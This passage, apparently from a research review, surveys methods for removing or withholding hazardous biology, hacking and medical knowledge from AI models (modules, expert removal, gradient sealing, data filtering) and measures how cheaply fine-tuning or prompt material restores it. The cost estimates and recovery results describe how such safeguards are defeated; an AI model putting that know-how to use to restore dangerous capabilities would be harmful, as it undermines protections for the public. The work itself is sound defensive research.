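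Roland and colleagues extend this to several subjects by adding one small, detachable module per subject to each layer. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, its general part and the virology module run together. The module learns from every batch of these papers, while the general part learns from only about half of the batches, chosen at random, because excluding it completely would make the model worse at virology when the module is on. On general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the rest of the model learns to work with or without it.

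Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach equally good predictions. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, and separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. With the module for stories about deadlines off, the modular model scored 0.61 on those stories, and a model trained with those stories filtered out scored 0.65. Both scores are far from zero because stories about deadlines are mostly ordinary English, so a model can predict much of their text without having read any.

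A larger model, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew.

The method helps most when a developer wants many versions of a model. Filtering requires a new training run for each version, so a general model and four specialist models would need five runs instead of one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that four modules, each on or off, allow 16 configurations. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

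Anthropic also says that some hazardous skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including modules and filters, can separate them cleanly. In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' paper, a reader asked whether the method would stay useful once models can keep learning and deduce the missing knowledge. Such deduction is probably less of a worry in virology than in cybersecurity, because many facts about viruses come from years of laboratory work and a model can't reason its way to them.

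### Moving knowledge that is already there

Selective Gradient Masking and detachable modules require training from scratch, so they don't help a developer with a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a method called REX that moves existing knowledge into removable parts. REX relies on the mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on.

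REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. It adds a copy of each and weakens the originals. In the next stage, hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. This stage also trains the router to send hazardous text to the copies and other text elsewhere. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to scramble the hazardous knowledge that remains.

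Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on WMDP biology before REX. After REX, it scored 80.8% with the extra experts in place and 32.4% without them, while its MMLU score was 80.1% with them and 77.2% without. The two versions share every other parameter, so most of the hazardous knowledge that the full version can use must depend on the extra experts. In a check on another model, Intern-S2, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the biology score.

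The researchers then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. The table shows Qwen3.5's biology score on WMDP before and after.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| REX, trained without the extra experts | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| REX, trained with the extra experts reattached, then removed again | 32.4 | 42.8 |

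In the RMU row, the model regained nearly all of its biology knowledge, although nobody was trying to recover it and the training data contained no life science. This is a problem for unlearning, because a company that downloads an unlearned model and adapts it for customer service could restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

The paper's main result for REX is in the bottom row, which applies to a developer who still has the extra experts. These experts absorb most of what the model learns or recovers about biology during training, and the developer deletes them before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so the third row, where the score roughly doubles, is a better guide to what happens after release.

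A further comparison suggests that this is because deleting the extra experts removed about 20 points' worth of knowledge in a way that ordinary training didn't reverse, while RMU only hid the rest. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after the deletion without the final round of RMU, and 63.0% when the researchers trained the public version directly. For Intern-S2, the two figures were 64.3% and 64.6%. A third model, Gemma 4, recovered less, reaching 55.7% compared with 70.2% after deletion alone. REX therefore improves on RMU, but much of its low initial score depends on RMU, which further training can undo. Someone who trained the public version on hazardous texts would presumably recover more.

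### Making weights resist further training

Some researchers instead try to prepare a model's weights so that later training on a forbidden subject achieves little. An early example is RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger applied their retraining test to a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A defence of this kind can look strong only because the testers chose poor settings for the attack.

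Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block a model from learning forbidden capabilities. Many units in a language model use an activation function that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. The training signal that passes back through a unit is proportional to the function's slope, so a unit with a strongly negative input passes back almost no signal and hardly learns.

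Gradient sealing has two stages. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample texts from the forbidden subject and records which units' inputs rise. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those units' inputs strongly negative on such texts, suppress forbidden answers, and preserve its performance on everything else.

To show that suppression alone isn't enough, the researchers applied existing unlearning methods to a small model that had never learned about 20 invented authors, then trained it on new facts about them. With RMU, one of these methods, a measure of how readily the model reproduced those facts still rose from 0.032 to 0.257. In a separate experiment, the units that changed most in a trial run on one set of facts also tended to change most when the model learned a different set (a correlation of 0.62). A developer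 can therefore partly predict which units an attacker's training will change most.

When the researchers blocked the training signal to the top 10% of these units, the model learned 24% less about the authors. Blocking randomly chosen units had a smaller effect, so the trial run had identified units that matter. But the model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without blocking. The researchers also controlled the attacker's training, which no developer can do after release.

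The complete method builds the blocking into the weights. In the reported tests, it resisted later training better than existing unlearning methods across several model families, on both WMDP questions and invented authors. It is a promising way to slow an attacker down, but an attacker who knows about the sealing could first try to push the units' inputs back up. The experience with RepNoise is also a reason to wait for tests by people determined to break the method.

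## Training language models without hazardous texts

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Developers can instead leave the relevant texts out of the pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues found that models trained this way relearned biology slowly, but their models were too small to answer questions about weapons research. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried filtering on models large enough to be tested on the biology part of WMDP.

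### A word list and a classifier

A pretraining set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and having a capable language model read all of them would be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter, in which a simple program checks every document and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier.

The program looks for 6,178 technical terms. The researchers compiled the list by using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to extract terms from 15,231 papers of the kind they wanted to exclude. They then used the model to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. One example is a page about the philosopher Albert Camus.

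The researchers trained the classifier, a much smaller language model, on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely a suspicious document is to contain hazardous biology, and the filter removes the document if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The filter should remove instructions for creating a pathogen but keep a notice asking people to cover their mouths when they cough, even if it mentions pathogens. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same facts in other kinds of text.

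A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final part, which contained more high-quality and specialized text.

Most of these documents were probably harmless, since the list includes terms like "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". When the researchers added the classifier and removed only documents it rated as more likely than not to be hazardous, they removed 0.94% of the main part's documents, about a ninth as many. They chose to remove too many documents because they were more worried about missing hazardous ones. In a test, the word list missed only about 2% of the documents it was meant to catch.

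Building both filtering stages and using them throughout took 0.83% as much computation as training one of the models.

### What the filtered models know

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered data trained on a few of the remaining documents twice to make up for the removed ones. The table shows each model's percentage scores on two versions of the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and its average score on four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

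| Filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, each answer judged separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final part | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the researchers judged each answer separately, all the filtered models scored close to chance. The unfiltered model didn't score very well either, so filtering lowered scores by only about 10 to 12 points. A commercial model learns much more, and the experiment can't show whether the same filter would keep its score as low.

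The strictest filter lowered the average score on general tests by half a point, and the other two raised it. With one model per filter, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The general tests are also a weak measure of knowledge in subjects close to the hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models high-school and college biology questions too, and filtering had little effect on the scores, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. A filter that removes documents about inactivated vaccines probably makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, but nobody measured by how much.

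The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. After the researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method trains the model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. At first it protected the model about as well as filtering did, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly removed the protection. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

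### Why the two tests disagree

The filtered models scored about 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice test, possibly because a model can often guess the correct option without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions, some of which may still contain subtler clues.

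In the other test, called a cloze test, the researchers show the model each answer separately and measure the probability it assigns to that answer as a continuation of the question. After adjusting for the answer's length, they count the most probable one as the model's choice. They left out questions that only make sense with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The test is harder because the model can't compare the options, although it still doesn't have to write its own answer.

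Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers searched for a change to the models' internal activity that would make them answer 32 questions correctly, then applied the same change on other questions. The change raised multiple-choice scores considerably but had little effect on cloze test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models to guess better. This seems likely, since real knowledge of biology should have helped on both tests.

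Proud and Fram's condition for open-weight models uses the highest score across all question formats, so it would use the multiple-choice score of about 35%. Taking the highest score is prudent for a developer who can't tell knowledge from guessing, but here it probably overstates what the models know.

### Information in the prompt

A model trained without texts on a hazardous subject can still use information about that subject when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

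A filtered model with internet access can still answer questions about the excluded texts, because a search tool can supply the same material. Filtering out virology texts removes facts about viruses, but the model still learns from its other training data how to understand a technical passage and apply it to a question. The model uses the same ability to read a car manual, so no filter aimed at virology could remove it without ruining the model.

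The open-book test is easy, though. Each answer is in the abstract, so success shows reading comprehension and not much reasoning. Someone planning to misuse biology would need a model that can combine many papers and notice when one leaves out a crucial step. A model without background knowledge might do badly at this even with access to all the papers. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test their models on such tasks, which were probably too hard for them anyway. A more capable model could look up the background too, so filtering is likely to offer less protection as models get better at research.

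Filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed the open-book questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text whether it comes from memory or from the prompt. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses. But no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge without being given any texts. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested asking for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second, instead of a bomb. The reader argued that preventing this would require removing all of physics and chemistry, or the model's skill at solving problems. This objection is serious for explosives, because knowledge of them follows largely from general chemistry, but it is weaker for virology.

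### Filtering single tokens

A developer who filters out whole documents has to either lose a mostly harmless article or keep its few hazardous sentences. A model can learn even from short passages. GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, but it learned some basic French from quotations scattered through them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology.

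Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens as medical or not. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as references to health. They selected 600 medical features of the model Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced a weaker response, so that it covered a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

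Running this procedure on an entire pretraining set would take too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a 224-million-parameter classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software.

The loss in pretraining measures how badly the model predicts each token, and Rathi and Radford leave the medical tokens out of it:

loss = Σ m_t × (−log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

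Here x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. Suppose a sentence reads "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch", and the classifier labels "inserted the catheter" as medical. The model gets no training in predicting those three words, but still learns from the rest of the sentence.

In this version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical words when it predicts "and went to lunch", so it may learn a little about what they mean. In a second version, called removal, the researchers also replace each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the medical words but has to learn from incomplete sentences.

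Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When both methods worsened the models' predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened their predictions of biology text less.

### A 7,000-fold loss of efficiency

To measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size, Rathi and Radford took each filtered model's loss on medical articles and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation to match a model trained with token removal, and about one-thirtieth to match one trained with whole documents removed. Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers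 of much larger models.

The ratio makes the difference between the models sound larger than it is. A model's loss falls slowly as training computation increases, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computation. The figure of 7,000 is also probably partly extrapolated. If training data grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much work it would take to teach it medicine later.

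Tests of medical knowledge gave similar results. On questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers as correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model's lack of knowledge can therefore be a safety problem if ordinary users are likely to ask about the missing subject, because the model may answer anyway.

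When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a sufficiently large model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains. But heavier filtering made models somewhat worse at everything, and the largest models tested had only 521 million parameters.

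The developer wants to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine, but even a perfect classifier would find only the tokens that are about medicine. Some of the most useful training material for a skill may never mention the subject. This is probably a bigger problem for hacking or persuasion than for virology.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject instead of making up an answer. But the model may be unable to recognize a harmful request without knowing something about the harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies of toxic language that give this worry some support. In both, models trained on data with less harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

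Some researchers suggest that filtering training data works better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing tendencies, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can assemble an insult from words it learned in other texts, but detailed knowledge of a virus comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

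Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words. That is easier than recognizing toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar words. Simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from other text almost as well as in the unfiltered model. They were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation because both subjects were unfamiliar.

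This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' work on token inoculation, which found that models refuse more precisely when they know the hazardous material, but the two experiments set tasks of very different difficulty. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford removed all medical questions from their ordinary requests, so their models never faced a borderline case. A model may be able to tell a medical question from a cooking question just because medicine is unfamiliar. Relying on unfamiliarity would probably make it refuse too much in related subjects, where it has also been trained on less text than usual.

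A model trained without hazardous texts may still be able to use them when a user supplies them in the prompt. Refusal training can also prevent some of this use, but it is useful mainly to a company that keeps the model's weights private.

### Second thoughts about open-weight models

Developers have already filtered the training data for models that work with genes and proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The open version of ESM3 leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

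Results so far are mixed. In an online discussion, O'Brien (2026) describes an Anthropic study that reached conclusions similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, but says these findings are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the filtered-out material or put it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien now thinks the paper should have put them first and worries that it gave "a too rosy picture".

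O'Brien specifically regrets a footnote's claim that a model with a search tool would add little risk, since people could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now says that this reflected the chatbots of summer 2025, and gives programming as a counterexample: O'Brien can already program, but still benefits enormously from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who could find and read the relevant papers might gain a lot from an agent that reads them and does much of the work. This makes the open-book result a more serious limitation than it seemed in 2025, because agents routinely work from material they look up.

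Rathi and Radford also expect that very capable models might learn from a few hazardous examples that slip through the filter or appear in the prompt. They think filtering would still help, because a model without this knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitor more to detect. But this, too, helps only a company that runs the model on its own computers.

O'Brien's other concern is that companies will present filtering as a complete solution. The example discussed is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October 2026, Moonshot said that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*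 (2026). O'Brien considered the results on Moonshot's own benchmarks weak and worried that the headlines left this out.

Tests by AISI support that concern. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into all of a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Claude Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it or use a jailbreak. Whatever Moonshot removed, Kimi could still hack about as well as Mythos, to which Anthropic restricts access. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't show that Kimi could get into a well-protected company.

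This is weak evidence against the kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Leaving hacking data out of that further training couldn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned in pretraining. Hacking is also harder to filter out than virology, because it draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for. O'Brien thinks filtering out offensive hacking may be difficult without harming ordinary software engineering, but had expected the same difficulty with biology.

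## What it costs to regain a withheld capability

Anyone with the weights of a filtered model can train it on the material its developer left out. Filtering offers much less protection if that training costs a few dollars than if it costs a few million.

Some of the clearest estimates of this cost come from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by guessing letters that their developers have hidden. Researchers use them to predict, for example, which mutations will damage a protein. The models might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the weights.

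Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found no correlation between the probabilities the model gave to variants of human viral proteins and how well those variants worked in experiments. They concluded that excluding the genomes had worked as intended, and published the weights, code and training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports over 100,000 downloads from the platform Hugging Face.

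Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that modest fine-tuning restored part of Evo 2's missing ability. The restored ability was still weak and carried over less well to more distantly related viruses. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was unclear how much ability there was to restore.

### Protein models with and without viruses

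For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins in their data. They used the design of an existing model, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full dataset contained about 49.5 million proteins of all kinds, of which 0.9% were viral. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the dataset, including proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones.

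In one test, researchers had the models rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two rose by almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. The filter therefore reduced performance specifically on viral proteins, and the reduction grew with model size.

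The effect varied widely between virus families, though. Most of the average loss at 3 billion parameters came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The filter made almost no difference for some other families.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Restoring the largest model's ability to guess hidden amino acids cost the most, at $47 to $79. This took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI, at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The model's ability to rank mutations came back sooner, for about $16 to $23. The two smallest models had already recovered by the first test, at a cost of at most 13 cents.

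The recovery seems to be genuine. Maiwald and colleagues further trained the restored model, the unfiltered model and a filtered one on laboratory measurements. On viral experiments held out of this training, the restored model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model was 0.063 behind.

Even data that the filter permits can partly restore a withheld capability. Training the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins only raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind.

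These tests measure how well a model predicts things about viral proteins, and nobody knows how that translates into an ability to cause harm. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Still, the $79 figure would have to be far too low for cost to be a serious obstacle.

### The price of undoing *Deep Ignorance*

In a footnote, Maiwald and colleagues make a similar estimate for the filtered language models of *Deep Ignorance*. The four fine-tuning runs in that paper took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips. One run therefore needs just under 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable texts, and note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

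The $50 that Maiwald and colleagues calculated is also the price of an attack that only partly worked, since the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one afterward. Full recovery might take several times as much computing, or better texts. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier work had tested, but fine-tuning costs so little that this was an easy standard to meet.

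Computing costs alone are therefore unlikely to stop anyone serious about undoing such a filter. Finding the right texts and knowing how to use them may be harder. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data, and one of their results supports this. When they filtered out only some virus families, their models got worse mainly at those families, so the models seem to need data on each particular family. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, and governments can't easily take it back. Such controls would work better for data that laboratories haven't yet published.

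### Chess models that never practised replies to check

A missing capability is easy to regain partly because the model learns much of it from the remaining training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this effect in chess, where a program can check whether each move is legal.

The researchers trained their models to predict the next move in chess games written as lists of moves. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and must deal with the threat immediately. The researchers left the replies to check in the games but did not train some of the models to predict them, much as Rathi and Radford masked the loss on medical words. They trained other models to predict a fraction f of the replies, or all of them.

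Marosi and Antal compared models at the same stage of general progress, which they measured by how well each model predicted everything except the withheld replies. They scored the odds of a legal reply, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king exposed. Their formula for the effect of withholding examples is

log-odds with a fraction f − log-odds with all examples = ln((f + t)/(1 + t)),

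where t is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add.

The formula assumes that a partly trained model's odds are a weighted average, with weight f on the odds of a fully trained model and weight 1 − f on the odds of one that never trained on the replies. The never-trained model's odds are t/(1 + t) times the fully trained model's, by the definition of t. Dividing the average by the fully trained model's odds gives f + (1 − f) × t/(1 + t), which simplifies to (f + t)/(1 + t).

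In the chess models, t fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 late in training. The table shows the resulting change in log-odds.

| Share of examples kept (f) | Early stage (t = 0.15) | Late stage (t = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

A change of −2.0 divides the odds of a legal reply by about 8, and a change of −4.2 divides them by about 68. These figures apply to a single position, and the score over all positions together changes by only about 60% as much. The table also shows why a filter has to be thorough. Late in training, missing a tenth of the examples cuts the log-odds deficit roughly in half.

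The formula predicted the scores of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 in log-odds, without any parameters fitted to the results. It also did fairly well (an error of 0.14) for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on only 30% of the statements naming a country's capital. For six other skills, such as closing brackets, its errors were between 0.26 and 1.7, so it does not hold in general.

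### A wider gap and a cheaper return

A model can fall further behind a fully trained model and yet become easier to repair. Suppose that, early in training, the fully trained model has odds of 7 to 1 of replying legally in some position, or 88%. With t = 0.15, a model that never practised such replies has odds of about 0.9 to 1, or 48%. Later, the fully trained model reaches 62 to 1, or 98%, while the other model, now with t = 0.015, is still at 48%, so the gap has widened only because the fully trained model improved.

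The never-trained model has still improved at the skills around the missing one, such as keeping track of the pieces and judging which moves are good. Marosi and Antal found that the legal reply it rated most likely was the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. The main thing it had not learned was that it had to respond to the check. It put about half of its probability on moves that would have been fine if the king had not been attacked.

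Models trained only on games without checks were almost as good at ranking the legal replies to check, so the skill did not come from training on such replies.

When the researchers put the replies to check back into training, the model's ranking of the legal replies didn't change. But within the first million tokens, under 1% of what a new model needs to learn the skill, the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check.

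From the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, the models reached a fixed target score with at most 0.1% to 0.8% of the tokens that a new model needed. Counting the steps that prepared the training software, the figure was 3% to 7.5%. Relearning took even fewer tokens as general ability improved, with the number falling about tenfold for every unit of log-odds by which a fully trained model at the same stage exceeded the target. The deficit and the number of tokens needed can move in opposite directions, because the deficit compares a model with another that keeps improving, while the target score is fixed.

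A low test score is a poor guide to how durable a filter is. Among models that scored near the bottom, the higher-scoring of two models needed less retraining only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. An estimate based on general progress was right 85% of the time.

### A scrambled rule and a missing programming language

Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network simply learns anything new faster than an untrained one. They scrambled the rule for replying to check, using a fixed code to replace each correct reply with a different move. The scrambled rule took just as much learning, but nothing in the rest of the games could help with it. New models needed almost the same number of tokens for either rule. Models that had already trained on the rest of the games needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so much of the saving was specific to the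 real skill.

They found the same pattern with a whole subject. They filtered out 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the remaining data. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they continued training it on ordinary unfiltered text, it closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

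That percentage makes the recovery look easier than it was, because the filter had let some Rust through. Including the Rust it had already read, the model needed 28% as much as the unfiltered model. It also took longer to regain the ability to write working code. At first, 18% of the programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 500 million tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

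These results are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% as much text as those models were pretrained on, whereas the figure for their Rust model was up to 13%. But only about 0.2% of their text was Rust, so their model saw roughly a million tokens of it, while O'Brien and colleagues used a few hundred times as much text on the missing subject. A more likely explanation is that Rust resembles other programming languages the model already knew, while knowing about one virus helps little in learning about another. If so, general progress would make up for missing data on skills much better than for missing data on separate facts.

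Filtering was still much more effective than unlearning. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check usually needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed. Some of the unlearned models regained most of the skill within 12 steps of training that included no replies to check, while the never-trained models barely improved.

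### Are larger models harder to restore?

Researchers disagree about whether a larger model needs a larger share of its pretraining data to regain a withheld capability. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, the share rose with model size. Their figures imply at most 0.04% for the two smallest models, about 0.1% at 150 million parameters and 0.3% at 650 million. At 3 billion it was between 0.25% and 0.42%, so the rise may have levelled off. Larger models learned more from each step, but the filter had also left them with a larger gap to close.

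Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical text, where larger models needed a smaller share. Marosi and Antal found no trend with model size among language models of 20 to 300 million parameters regaining astronomy, Rust or Chinese. But they measured the share differently, relative to the amount of text on the subject that an unfiltered model needs.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies scaled pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If recovery always took the same number of tokens, that number as a share of pretraining tokens would stay constant in the first study and fall with model size in the second. Glarou and Jaggi also increased the data with model size. Their filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to recover at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03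 billion. The share fell about twelvefold, almost entirely because the larger model had trained on nine times as much text.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger protein models also needed more tokens in absolute terms, about a billion at 650 million parameters compared with at most 131 million for the two smallest. How recovery was measured may also matter. In both medical studies, the attacker trained the model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and then tested it on other PubMed papers. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages instead. A filtered model could therefore partly catch up by getting used to how these papers are written, and larger models may do this faster. The protein models had no similar way to catch up.

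Rathi and Radford chose the best learning rate for each model they attacked, but Maiwald and colleagues used the same attack settings for every model size, which may have made capabilities look harder to restore in the largest models than they are.

However, an attacker's computing bill can rise with model size even when the share falls, because each token costs more to process in a larger model. In the protein study, the bill rose from cents to tens of dollars. It is unclear whether it would become a real obstacle for the largest language models, but the developer's costs rise too, and so far the attacker has paid only a tiny fraction of them.

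### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during pretraining but does not make the subject hard to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi propose DETER, a method meant to do both. Medicine again stood in for hazardous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, from a collection of web pages and pretrained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that changed the weights to make the model's predictions worse on the most medical of the removed documents.

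The table shows how many tokens of PubMed papers, in millions, an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The researchers made the RMU models by applying RMU, an unlearning method, to filtered models after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
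| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering documents alone grew from threefold at the smallest size to over twentyfold at the largest. The method barely affected the model's predictions of general text, although the model was somewhat worse at biology questions than one trained with filtering alone.

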